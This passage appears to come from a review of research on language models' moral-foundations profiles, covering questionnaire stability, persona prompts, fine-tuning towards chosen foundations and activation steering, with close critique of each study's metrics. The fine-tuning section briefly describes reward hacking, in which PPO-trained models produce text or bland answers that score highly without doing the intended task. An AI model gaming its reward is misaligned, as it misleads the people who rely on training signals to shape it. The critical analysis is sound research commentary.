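Oliver and colleagues tested whether the order of the vignettes affected the ratings. They gave each model the same 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time, and calculated the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between vignettes rather than between repeats. A value of 1 means the model gave each vignette the same rating all five times.

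| Model | All vignettes | Loyalty | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Claude | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Loyalty, where Kirgis found the largest gap between models and people, is much less stable than sanctity, though the correlations overstate the instability. If a model rates nearly every loyalty vignette 1 and occasionally gives a 2, the ratings hardly vary between vignettes, so the correlation will be low even if the average loyalty score barely moves. Gemini's correlation of 0.05 means that it didn't consistently rate some loyalty violations as worse than others, but its overall loyalty score could still be reliable.

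The study may also overstate stability, because the opening prompt told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning. Oliver and colleagues report setting the temperature to 0, but they used public chat websites, which don't normally offer that setting. Some of the variation may therefore be random rather than an effect of order.

### Whether the scores measure values

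Even a stable score could measure the wrong thing. One way to check is to compare two instruments based on the same theory. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), by Nunes and colleagues, gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general principles, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describe specific violations. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produced valid results, and their questionnaire scores barely predicted how they rated the vignettes. A model could rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality and still rate an employee's betrayal of his company as only slightly wrong.

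The model may respond differently to the questionnaire and the vignettes because they resemble different kinds of text in its training data. The questionnaire's abstract statements may elicit patterns from discussions of ethics, while the vignettes may elicit patterns from people's reactions to everyday behaviour. This explanation is simpler than calling models "hypocrites", which misleadingly implies that a model has one set of values and pretends to have another.

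Oliver and colleagues consider the disagreement between the two instruments unsurprising because one measures abstract principles and the other measures judgements in context. That is a fair defence of the instruments, but it also means researchers can't treat either as a measure of the model's general moral profile. Oliver and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ji and colleagues, in which neither instrument predicted how models chose between moral statements.

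*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), by Peereboom and colleagues, raises a more basic problem. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as concern for loyalty directly. They infer it from answers that they believe the trait causes. In its simplest form, the assumption is

*a*_i = λ_i *η* + *e*_i

where *a*_i is the answer to item *i*, measured from the average answer, *η* is the person's level of the trait, λ_i is how strongly the item reflects it, and *e*_i is everything else that affects the answer. Psychologists test this by giving the items to many people. If those who score high on one loyalty item also tend to score high on the others, a shared trait is a reasonable explanation.

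Asking one model the same questions 50 times isn't equivalent to asking 50 people, because the model's answers differ only through randomness or changes to the prompt. The average of six loyalty items is still a number between 0 and 5, but it may not measure any trait, in which case researchers would be wrong to interpret it as a value the model holds. Andersen and Dichas describe a possible case, in which a persona made a model start engaging with a questionnaire it had not engaged with before.

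Some MFQ-30 items make little sense for a model. Respondents say, for example, whether they are proud of their country's history (loyalty) and whether they would obey a commanding officer if they were soldiers (authority). A model has no country, so its answer may reflect what people usually say or how its developer trained it to talk about itself. The vignettes avoid this problem because the model judges other people's behaviour.

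Comparing many models comes closer to the test that psychologists use. Kirgis correlated average foundation scores across his models and found that loyalty, authority and sanctity rise and fall together, as MFT predicts. The theory also groups care with fairness, but these two don't correlate strongly. Care correlates strongly with both authority and sanctity. The theory therefore describes only some of the differences between models. Models from the same provider share data and training methods, so 21 models provide less evidence than 21 unrelated people would.

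Other evidence suggests caution. Yu and colleagues cite research in which models' answers varied too little and were only weakly related to the measures they should relate to. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, concludes that models generally appear to avoid harm and often prioritise fairness, but that such results don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's training data may have included answers to the MFQ, in which case its profile could partly reflect the people who posted them.

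### Whether prompted shifts carry over to other tasks

Prompts that change a model's moral profile can also change its behavior on other tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with a conversation in which a charity worker asks DaVinci2 to donate to Save the Children. For each foundation, they tried several prompts and chose the one that most increased that foundation's score relative to the other foundations. They then ran the conversation 20 times with each chosen prompt and with each political persona. The model could give $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250.

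| Target of the prompt | Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No added prompt | $93 ± 15 |
| Care | You do not like to cause harm. | $88 ± 35 |
| Fairness | You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | $108 ± 17 |
| Loyalty | You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | $145 ± 6 |
| Authority | You believe in traditional roles. | $98 ± 36 |
| Sanctity | You believe that some people are more important than others. | $112 ± 15 |
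| Liberal persona | You are politically liberal. | $96 ± 8 |
| Moderate persona | You are politically moderate. | $79 ± 10 |
| Conservative persona | You are politically conservative. | $24 ± 51 |

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that donations were 39% lower with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. But the care prompt hardly changed donations compared with no prompt. Only the loyalty prompt and the conservative persona clearly stand out.

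With the conservative persona, the model declined to donate in 7 of 10 runs. If those refusals count as $0 in the average, the other 3 donations were about $80 each, almost the same as with the moderate persona. The refusals also don't match human behaviour. In a meta-analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, American conservatives gave more to charity than liberals.

The experiment shows that prompts affect donations, but not that they do so by changing the model's moral foundations. "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" mentions sacrifice, which could encourage generosity directly. The sanctity prompt doesn't mention purity. Abdulhai and colleagues tried other loyalty prompts, such as "You are a team player", but report donations only for the one that raised the loyalty score most. The link would be more convincing if several differently worded prompts raised both the loyalty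 score and donations by similar amounts.

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence from 12 models, including GPT-5.2. They gave each model a set of questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral foundation, and told it that these answers described its moral orientation. The model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian, each on a scale from −10 to 10.

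The table shows how far the average scores moved when the answers endorsed a foundation instead of rejecting it. The last two columns give the average distance a model moved across both scales.

| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift | Distance, answering as itself | Distance, predicting another person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
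| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Sanctity | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Endorsing care or fairness moves models towards the economic left and social libertarianism, while endorsing the binding foundations mainly moves them towards social authoritarianism. These shifts fit the link between moral foundations and politics in people. They are better evidence than the donation task because they cover more models and every foundation moves the scores in the expected direction.

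The figures compare two extremes, though, so they overstate how far a model would move from its ordinary answers. The two questionnaires also overlap. The MFQ includes an item on whether all children need to learn respect for authority, and the Political Compass includes one on the importance of discipline for children. A model told that it agrees with the first could agree with the second simply because that answer is consistent with the prompt. Because both are questionnaires, the study also can't show that the shift would affect a model's advice or actions.

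### What a persona changes, and for how long

When Yuan and colleagues described the moral orientation as belonging to someone else and asked the model to predict that person's answers, the shifts were only about 9% larger on average than when they assigned the orientation to the model itself (last two columns of the table). Telling a model that it values authority therefore has nearly the same effect as asking it how someone who values authority would answer. This suggests that the prompt mainly changes whose answers the model produces, and gives little reason to think that the model has adopted new values.

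Prompting is enough for a researcher who wants arguments that might appeal to conservatives, because the text only has to reflect their concerns, provided someone checks it for caricature. But if a developer wants a model to weigh loyalty more heavily in all its advice, the shift from prompting must also appear in unfamiliar situations, and tests with donations and political questionnaires provide only limited evidence that it does.

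The studies also don't show how long a persona lasts within a conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues restarted the prompt for each questionnaire item, and their published donation conversations end after a few exchanges. A persona could fade over a long conversation, or the user could contradict it. Testing this would require giving the model the persona once, continuing with unrelated topics and repeating the questionnaire at intervals.

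The effect ends when the persona is removed from the prompt, so the same model can answer as a liberal in one conversation and as a conservative in the next. This makes prompting easy to try and undo, but whoever controls the prompt can also replace the persona.

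## Training a model towards chosen moral foundations

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can shift the model's moral responses without a persona in every prompt. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of one model, each towards a different foundation, and measured large improvements with their own classifiers. There is little evidence that people would notice the difference. The 2024 paper includes no moral questionnaire or human ratings, and the 2026 work that builds on it measures only how closely answers resemble reference answers.

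### Rewards from moral classifiers

Dognin and colleagues first trained a classifier for each of the five foundations. Each classifier scores a model's answer from 0 to 1, and this score is used as the reward. The labels appear to come from Social Chemistry 101, whose annotators judged everyday actions. Negative judgements became 0, and neutral or positive ones became 1.

An answer can therefore receive a high loyalty reward without expressing loyalty. For example, "Drink plenty of water" would presumably score highly on all five classifiers, because hardly anyone would condemn it.

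The team then fine-tuned OpenAssistant, an open chat model with 12 billion weights, five separate times. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The model writes answers to questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a classifier scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far each update can move the model. For foundation *i*, the aim is to maximise the average reward:

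*J*_i(π) = E[*r*_i(*x*, *y*)]

Here π is the model, *x* is a question, *y* is the model's answer and *r*_i is the classifier's score.

A model trained this way can start producing strange text that scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking. Researchers usually guard against it by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In *ComVas*, a demonstration of the same system, Padhi, Dognin and colleagues instead checked the answers by hand after each pass through 28,160 training questions. The English deteriorated after the second pass for all five models, so they kept the versions from that point. Such a check catches garbled text but not fluent answers that earn a high reward by being bland.

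The table shows the average reward on 5,000 questions that were not used in training. Dognin and colleagues call the five trained models "moral agents" and interpret the reward as the probability that an answer conforms to the foundation.

| Foundation | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% | 22.0 |
| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% | 7.2 |
| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% | 23.8 |
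| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% | 7.3 |
| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% | 14.7 |

The agents were tested on new questions, but each was graded by the same classifier that had rewarded it during training. The gains therefore show that PPO raised the reward, which is what it is designed to do. They don't show that a reader would find more loyalty in the loyalty agent's answers. Dognin and colleagues also don't report how accurate the classifiers are. Mformer's modest results on rules from the Moral Integrity Corpus are a reason to be cautious about such scores, although its task was different.

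Another gap is that the table gives each agent's score only for its own foundation. If the loyalty agent also improved by 20 points on care and sanctity, training made its answers less objectionable in general and did not shift its profile towards loyalty. Running all five classifiers on all five agents would have been an easy way to settle this.

### Combining the agents according to a user's profile

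People differ in how much weight they give each foundation, so Dognin and colleagues define the ideal answer relative to a moral profile *c*, with one weight per foundation:

reward = *c*₁*r*₁ + *c*₂*r*₂ + … + *c*₅*r*₅

If a user gives care and fairness a weight of 1 and everything else 0, an answer with a care reward of 0.9 and a fairness reward of 0.6 would earn 1.5.

The system trains a sixth model, also based on OpenAssistant, on 91,000 examples instead of optimising this sum directly. The model receives the question, the profile and the five agents' answers, and learns to reproduce a reference answer from the Moral Integrity Corpus. The profiles also come from the corpus, so they presumably record the foundations annotators attached to a reply rather than a real person's questionnaire scores.

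Dognin and colleagues tested this combined system with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines the two.

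Suppose the reference is "You should keep your promises to friends". The answer "You should not keep your promises to friends" contains all seven reference words in order and scores 0.93. "Stand by people who trusted your word" shares only "your" with the reference and scores 0.14, although it gives nearly the same advice.

The combined system had the highest ROUGE scores overall, ahead of the original OpenAssistant and two Llama 2 models given definitions of the desired values and five examples for each. A Llama 2 model prompted to combine the five agents' answers scored lowest. The results appear only as bar charts. The axis of the chart that Padhi and colleagues published stops at 0.14, so even the best system shared little wording with the references.

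Unlike the reward scores, ROUGE doesn't depend on the reward classifiers. But it was used to test the combined system rather than the agents, and only that system was trained on the corpus's answers, so its higher score could come from learning their length and style. A fairer comparison would fine-tune OpenAssistant on the same 91,000 examples, once without the agents' answers and once without the profile.

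An example in *ComVas* suggests what ROUGE can miss. A user who has selected care and fairness asks what to do about a girlfriend who threatened to kill herself if he left her. The care agent's answer is that threats of self-harm always need to be taken seriously. The combined answer leaves out this advice, which was the most important, and repeats the fairness agent's suggestion of a neutral third party almost word for word. A single example can't show how often the system drops advice from a foundation the user selected.

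### Preference optimization and combinatorial fusion

Later work replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward classifier during training. Each training example has a question *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. The method compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀:

*L* = −log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

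The first logarithm in the brackets measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The number β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between them. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If they reach 2 and −3 with β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.47.

In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) used DPO to train five agents from OpenAssistant. They divided the Moral Integrity Corpus by foundation label and trained one agent on each part. The corpus pairs chatbot replies with human revisions, so the revised replies were presumably the preferred answers.

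Their August 2026 system combines the agents' answers in five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, splits each answer into short moral claims.
2. The software pools the claims from all five agents and forms every possible pair. Fifteen claims would give 105 pairs.
3. A logistic regression classifier on fixed sentence embeddings gives each pair five scores, one per foundation.
4. Combinatorial fusion merges these five sets of scores into one ranking.
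5. GPT-4.1 nano rewrites the top pair as an answer.

In the fourth step, the software forms all 26 possible groups of two to five score sets. It combines each group in four ways, by averaging scores or ranks, with or without weights, producing 104 new score sets. It keeps the five most "diverse" and repeats the process until little diversity remains or it has completed six rounds. It then averages the last five by rank.

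Wu and colleagues present this as a way to exploit moral disagreement between the agents, but by this stage the agents no longer supply the scores. The classifier scores all the claims, whichever agent wrote them. The diversity measure also ignores an obvious kind of disagreement. If *f*_A(*i*) is the *i*-th highest score in set A, the diversity between A and B is

√( Σ (*f*_A(*i*) − *f*_B(*i*))² / *n* )

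where *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose three pairs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for care but 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for loyalty. The two foundations favour opposite pairs, yet both lists of scores are identical once sorted, so the diversity is zero.

The team evaluated the answers with BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their vectors instead of requiring identical words. The table shows the average BERTScore F1 on the corpus's test questions.

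| System | F1 BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Five single agents | 0.8533 to 0.8663 |
| The five agents after two rounds of debate | 0.8698 |
| Two 2025 systems by Dognin and colleagues | 0.8728 and 0.8754 |
| Fusion, March 2026 version | 0.8849 |
| Fusion, August 2026 version, one round | 0.9007 |
| Fusion, August 2026 version, several rounds | 0.9098 |
| August version with a random pair of claims | 0.8827 |
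| The agents' full answers combined directly | 0.8621 |

Choosing a pair at random beats the best single agent by 0.016, more than a third of the full system's lead of 0.044. Wu and colleagues note that the reference answers are usually short, so much of the improvement may come from reducing long answers to one or two claims. Using two pairs instead of one lowers the full system's score to 0.8936, which fits this explanation. The ranking still seems to contribute, since the top-ranked pair scores 0.027 higher than a random one.

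The March result is less reliable. *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) compared the 26 candidates with the human reference and kept the best, so the system used the reference to choose its output. The August paper describes a final ranking that doesn't need the reference. But the score it reports for its worked example comes from the best combinations in the last round, not the five-way average it describes, so it is unclear whether the headline result avoids the problem completely.

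Even if the 0.9098 score had no flaws, it would be little evidence about moral foundations, because it doesn't measure whether the loyalty agent's answers express more loyalty than the care agent's. The August procedure includes no user profile, so it can't adapt an answer to a person who values authority more than fairness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore misses aspects of value alignment and call human evaluation essential.

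### Training towards moral or immoral actions

Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *HISTOIRESMORALES* that preference training can change which actions a model favours, though not which foundations. They translated 12,000 short English stories into French and adapted them to French culture. Each story gives a norm, a situation and a person's intention, followed by one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, a man out with friends either answers his parents' call before going to the bar or ignores it.

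They used DPO to train Mistral 7B, an open generative model, to prefer the moral actions in one experiment and the immoral actions in another. To test it on 3,500 other stories, they compared the perplexity of the two versions of each story:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w*_t | earlier words) )

*T* is the number of words or word fragments, and *w*_t is the one at position *t*. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

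Training on 84 stories had a visible effect, and 840 were enough to make the model favour the chosen kind of action almost every time. This worked in both directions and both languages, though the model was slightly harder to shift in French. Shifting a model's preferences may therefore take far fewer examples than the 91,000 Dognin and colleagues used for their combined system.

However, perplexity may not predict what the model would recommend. Before DPO, the instruction-tuned Mistral gave the moral action lower perplexity in 46% of English stories and 49% of French ones, roughly chance. When a prompt stated the norm and asked it to choose, it picked the moral action 94% of the time in English and 84% in French. DPO directly changes the probabilities used to compute perplexity, so prompting the model to choose after training would be a more independent test.

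The same method could target a moral foundation with different training pairs. In the example of a friend's mistake at work, the preferred action in a loyalty dataset would be to keep quiet rather than tell the boss, while in a fairness dataset it might be the reverse. Both actions would have to be defensible, or the model could learn to avoid wrongdoing instead of weighing loyalty against fairness. That distinction is probably harder to learn, so 84 pairs might not be enough.

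### Selecting arguments with a fine-tuned classifier

Researchers can also influence the foundations in a text without training the system that writes it. Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise foundations and used it to choose material for Project Debater, an IBM system that composes arguments. Given a topic, a side and a set of foundations, the system retrieves sentences from 400 million news articles. It uses the BERT classifier to remove any sentence that expresses no foundation or one outside the requested set, before Project Debater builds an argument from the rest.

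The classifier was better than the alternatives but still weak. On 220 arguments with human labels, it had a macro-F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a BERT classifier trained on tweets.

Two of the researchers marked the foundations they found in 60 finished arguments. The table shows the share of each.

| Requested foundations | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
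| Care and fairness | 17% | 36% | 6% | 35% | 6% |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 16% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 9% |
| No request | 11% | 21% | 4% | 54% | 10% |

Asking for care and fairness raised their combined share from 32% to 53%. Asking for the binding foundations did not raise their combined share, which was 66%, slightly below the 68% in arguments with no request, although loyalty's own share rose from 4% to 10%.

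Unlike the training studies above, this one used human judges. Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the arguments from most effective (1) to least. The care and fairness arguments had an average rank of 1.72, compared with 2.08 for arguments with no requested foundation and 2.20 for the binding arguments. Conservatives also ranked the care and fairness arguments first. Their ranking might reflect their moral concerns, but the researchers had also rated the binding arguments as slightly less argumentative, and three people are too few to represent either group. Alshomary and colleagues call the results preliminary.

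### Delphi's unplanned profile

Training can also give a model a moral profile that nobody specified. Delphi, for example, was trained on everyday moral judgements without foundation labels. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested it with an adapted Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Care and fairness scored highest, followed by authority, with loyalty last.

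Delphi could only label a statement as good, bad or neutral, so Fraser and colleagues gave it several rewordings of each questionnaire item instead of asking for a rating, and counted how often its labels supported the item's foundation. Delphi agreed with every statement in the questionnaire's second half. Those answers could not distinguish the foundations, so they also tested whether it rejected milder opposites of the statements. For the item about pride in one's country's history, one opposite was "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history." A proud citizen could reasonably agree with that, so Delphi's low loyalty score may partly reflect the wording.

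Fraser and colleagues link the profile to the people who supplied the judgements. Most were probably online crowdworkers, who tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. Combining many answers into one label would also have removed minority views. This explanation is plausible, but Fraser and colleagues inferred the annotators' politics from studies of similar workers, and they didn't give the model the questionnaire before its moral training. Later studies by Kirgis and by Oliver and colleagues found low ratings for loyalty violations in general-purpose models, so Delphi's training data may not be the whole cause.

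The profile also predicted specific judgements poorly. People who rely mainly on care and individual rights tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi judged the acts in all five such stories wrong. It also judged 11 of 16 acts wrong that were merely odd, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

### Other training studies from 2025 and 2026

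Recent studies come close to training models on a foundation profile but do not quite do so. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the Moral Integrity Corpus. The training texts cover the judgement, the foundations, and the consequences of the actions in a reply. The foundations help the model find faults, and the tests measure social bias, toxic language and responses to attempts to bypass safeguards. The training is not meant to make the model give one foundation more weight than another.

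*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o to make the choices calculated to be best under an economic formula. In the formula, a single number, κ, sets how much weight an agent gives to moral considerations as opposed to its own payoff. This design is more useful because it provides an exact target, which the moral foundations studies lack. But it uses a different theory of morality, and κ can't be used to distinguish loyalty from sanctity.

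The direct evidence on training towards individual foundations therefore comes mainly from the papers by Dognin et al., Padhi et al. and Wu et al. These papers all use OpenAssistant 12B and the Moral Integrity Corpus and share an author, Djallel Bouneffouf of IBM, so they are not independent replications. In November 2025, Kirgis still hoped his results would encourage others to fine-tune open models using moral foundations theory.

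The economic study suggests a way to train a model towards chosen moral foundations. A researcher could choose a target profile, such as the average scores of a surveyed population, write training answers that fit it, and fine-tune an open model on them. The test should use the Moral Foundations Vignettes or realistic requests for advice, because a model trained on questionnaire answers could learn to fill in the questionnaire without changing how it responds elsewhere. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original model, prompted with a persona that has the same profile, would show whether training achieves anything that a prompt can't.

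## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's answers by adding a direction to its internal vectors while it runs, without a persona prompt or further training. Two 2026 studies of steering moral foundations reached different conclusions. Yu and colleagues report that steering shifted questionnaire scores as intended in almost every case across 14 models. Andersen and Dichas found that it flattened models' moral profiles, while a short persona prompt brought them closer to the average Norwegian profile. The two teams measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement. Neither study shows that steering can raise one foundation without changing the others.

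### From reading a direction to adding it

A classifier built on fixed embeddings scores a text for loyalty by how far the text's vector extends along a loyalty direction. Steering moves the vector further along that direction, and the model continues its computation from the changed vector. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses the weights of a linear probe as the direction to add.

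Researchers can also skip the probe and use a difference in means, which is the average activation vector for one set of texts minus the average for a contrasting set. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers record the vector at one layer for the last token of each text.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The vectors for two care violations, (5, 2) and (7, 4), average to (6, 3), and those for two contrast texts, (1, 1) and (3, −1), average to (2, 0). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), which has length 5, so scaling it to length one gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

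To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the vector *h* that the model has computed:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

With *h* = (1, 2) and *α* = 2, the new vector is (2.6, 3.2). Its score along the care direction rises from 2.0 to 4.0, an increase of *α*. A negative *α* lowers the score.

Adding *αv* also changes the score along any other direction that isn't at right angles to *v*. If *u* is a loyalty direction of length one, the loyalty score rises by *α*(*v* · *u*). Here *v* · *u* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity is 0.5, steering towards care with *α* = 2 would also raise the loyalty score by 1.

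A direction that accurately detects a moral foundation in text may still be poor at steering the model. For example, the care direction could partly track whether a text mentions children, which the model might not use when it rates a moral statement. Researchers therefore have to test how steering with the direction affects the model's answers.

### Directions built from vignettes

Yu and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They tested both the base version of each model, which is trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant.

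The team had GPT-5-mini write more Moral Foundations Vignettes in the style of the originals, giving 216 to 242 per foundation. They also prepared 216 vignettes about people who break a social convention without doing anything immoral. Each foundation's steering direction is the difference between the model's activations on vignettes that violate the foundation and its activations on the social convention vignettes.

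Experts reviewed the generated vignettes, and 39 participants rated a sample of original and generated ones. The average wrongness rating was 3.45 out of 5 for the original vignettes and 3.31 for the generated ones. This difference was within the margin the team had set for treating them as equivalent.

### The test on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on ordinary writing by feeding posts from the Reddit corpus to each model and measuring how far the resulting vectors extended along each direction. They kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, which makes the test easier than labelling a real archive.

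They compared the scores of moral and non-moral posts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other. They then divided this distance by the typical spread within each set. The result ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across all foundations and base models. They conclude that models acquire moral structure from predicting text, before any instruction tuning.

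The separation is real but weak. The paper reports AUCs above 0.55. Across the base models, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty, only slightly better than guessing, to 0.61 for authority. GPT-4o-mini, prompted by Chen and colleagues, averaged 0.80 on Reddit comments, although that test used different posts and comparison groups.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the team used the same posts to pick the layer with the greatest separation for each model and foundation. In other layers, moral posts sometimes scored below non-moral ones. This happened in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and 4% in the instruction-tuned version.

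The models may have the information despite the low AUC. The directions came from one-sentence vignettes, and the last token of a rambling post may be a poor summary of it. A probe trained on Reddit posts could do much better. But the result gives little reason to use these directions as classifiers.

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on separation. It increased the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The comparison favours the base models because it uses the layer where the base version did best. That choice could explain some of the apparent reductions, so the increases are more convincing.

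### How separate the foundations are

Yu and colleagues' comparisons between foundations only partly support their description of the foundations as "highly separable". The distance between loyalty and authority ranged from only 0.06 to 0.27 across models, and they acknowledge that no model encodes the two as well-separated directions. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the rest. These results do not match the division into individualizing and binding foundations.

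Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used another method and found a similar mix of difference and overlap. He trained a linear probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, on pairs of moral and neutral sentences. In a base model with about 1 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The foundations therefore have distinct directions, but these overlap more than the directions for the non-moral concepts.

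He found no evidence of the individualizing and binding groups either, though his test could not have established them. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have a *p*-value of 0.10. He also had only 32 training pairs per foundation, and noise in the directions tends to pull their similarity towards zero, so the true overlap may be larger than 0.26.

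For steering, the overlap means that adding a care direction will probably also push the model towards other moral concerns.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A foundation direction may mix several narrower concepts. To separate them, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of candidate directions while using only a few at a time:

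*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant vector. Most of the *f* values are zero. The autoencoder for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B has about 131,000 features and uses 64 of them for each token. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to respond to something narrow, such as descriptions of physical suffering.

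For each foundation, the team selected the ten features whose directions were most similar to the foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described each feature based on the web texts that activated it most strongly. Five people with expertise in moral foundations then checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

Some of the care features look convincing, including one for graphic accounts of extreme suffering. Other features are only loosely related to morality. A fairness feature responds to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies, and an authority feature responds to job titles containing the word "assistant". The authority direction may therefore capture a good deal of vocabulary about institutions and expertise that has little to do with whether people should obey. The team found no high-confidence loyalty features, which they attribute to searching only 50,000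 documents.

### Steering on the MFQ-2

Yu and colleagues then used the foundation directions to steer all 14 models on the MFQ-2, averaging equality and proportionality into a single fairness score. They changed the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would give its rating. They calculated each rating from the probabilities of the five possible answers, without generating any text.

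The same *α* can be a large change in one model and a small one in another, because the typical length of the vectors differs. The team therefore expressed the strength as a fraction of the layer's typical vector length *r*:

*ρ* = *α* / *r*

If the vectors at a layer typically have length 50, *ρ* = 0.20 means adding a vector of length 10. They tested seven values from −0.20 to 0.20 and fitted a straight line to the resulting change in the score:

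change in score = *k* × *ρ*

A combination of model and foundation passed if the line sloped upwards, explained at least 90% of the variation and had a *p*-value of at most 0.05. Of the 70 combinations, 68 passed. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model.

The slopes varied widely, and a straight line can pass the filter even when the change in score is too small to matter. Llama-3.1 8B had a slope of 0.41 in its base version and 1.42 after instruction tuning, so the strongest steering would raise its score by about 0.08 and 0.28 points, respectively, on the 1–5 scale. Instruction tuning raised Mistral 7B's slope from 0.13 to 2.62, which would increase the effect of the strongest steering from about 0.03 points to 0.52. In the Qwen models, instruction tuning reduced the slope by a factor of two to four.

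Steering did little damage to general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in any of the 11 models tested.

The team also steered four models with the sum of the ten sparse features for each foundation. The slope was steeper than with the ordinary direction in 17 of 20 cases. But in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, steering with the features lowered the MMLU score by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary direction, so part of their stronger effect may come from disturbing the model more.

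### Why 68 out of 70 is weaker than it looks

The team tested every layer and reported the layer with the steepest slope among those that passed the filter. A pass therefore means that steering worked in at least one layer, out of 32 in the case of Llama-3.1 8B.

A random direction might also pass the linearity filter, because most smooth functions are nearly straight over a small enough range. The line would slope upwards about half the time. If a model had only five layers that responded independently, the chance of at least one upward slope would be 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%, about the same as 68 out of 70. The *p*-value does little to rule this out, because the scores contain no sampling noise.

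Yu and colleagues report no steering with random directions, so we can't tell whether random directions would produce much smaller slopes than the foundation directions. If they did, the choice of direction would still matter. A fair comparison would give the random directions the same search over layers.

The 68 passes also cover only the foundation each direction was meant to change. A care direction that raised all five scores equally would still pass. A direction that simply made the model give higher ratings could pass for every foundation.

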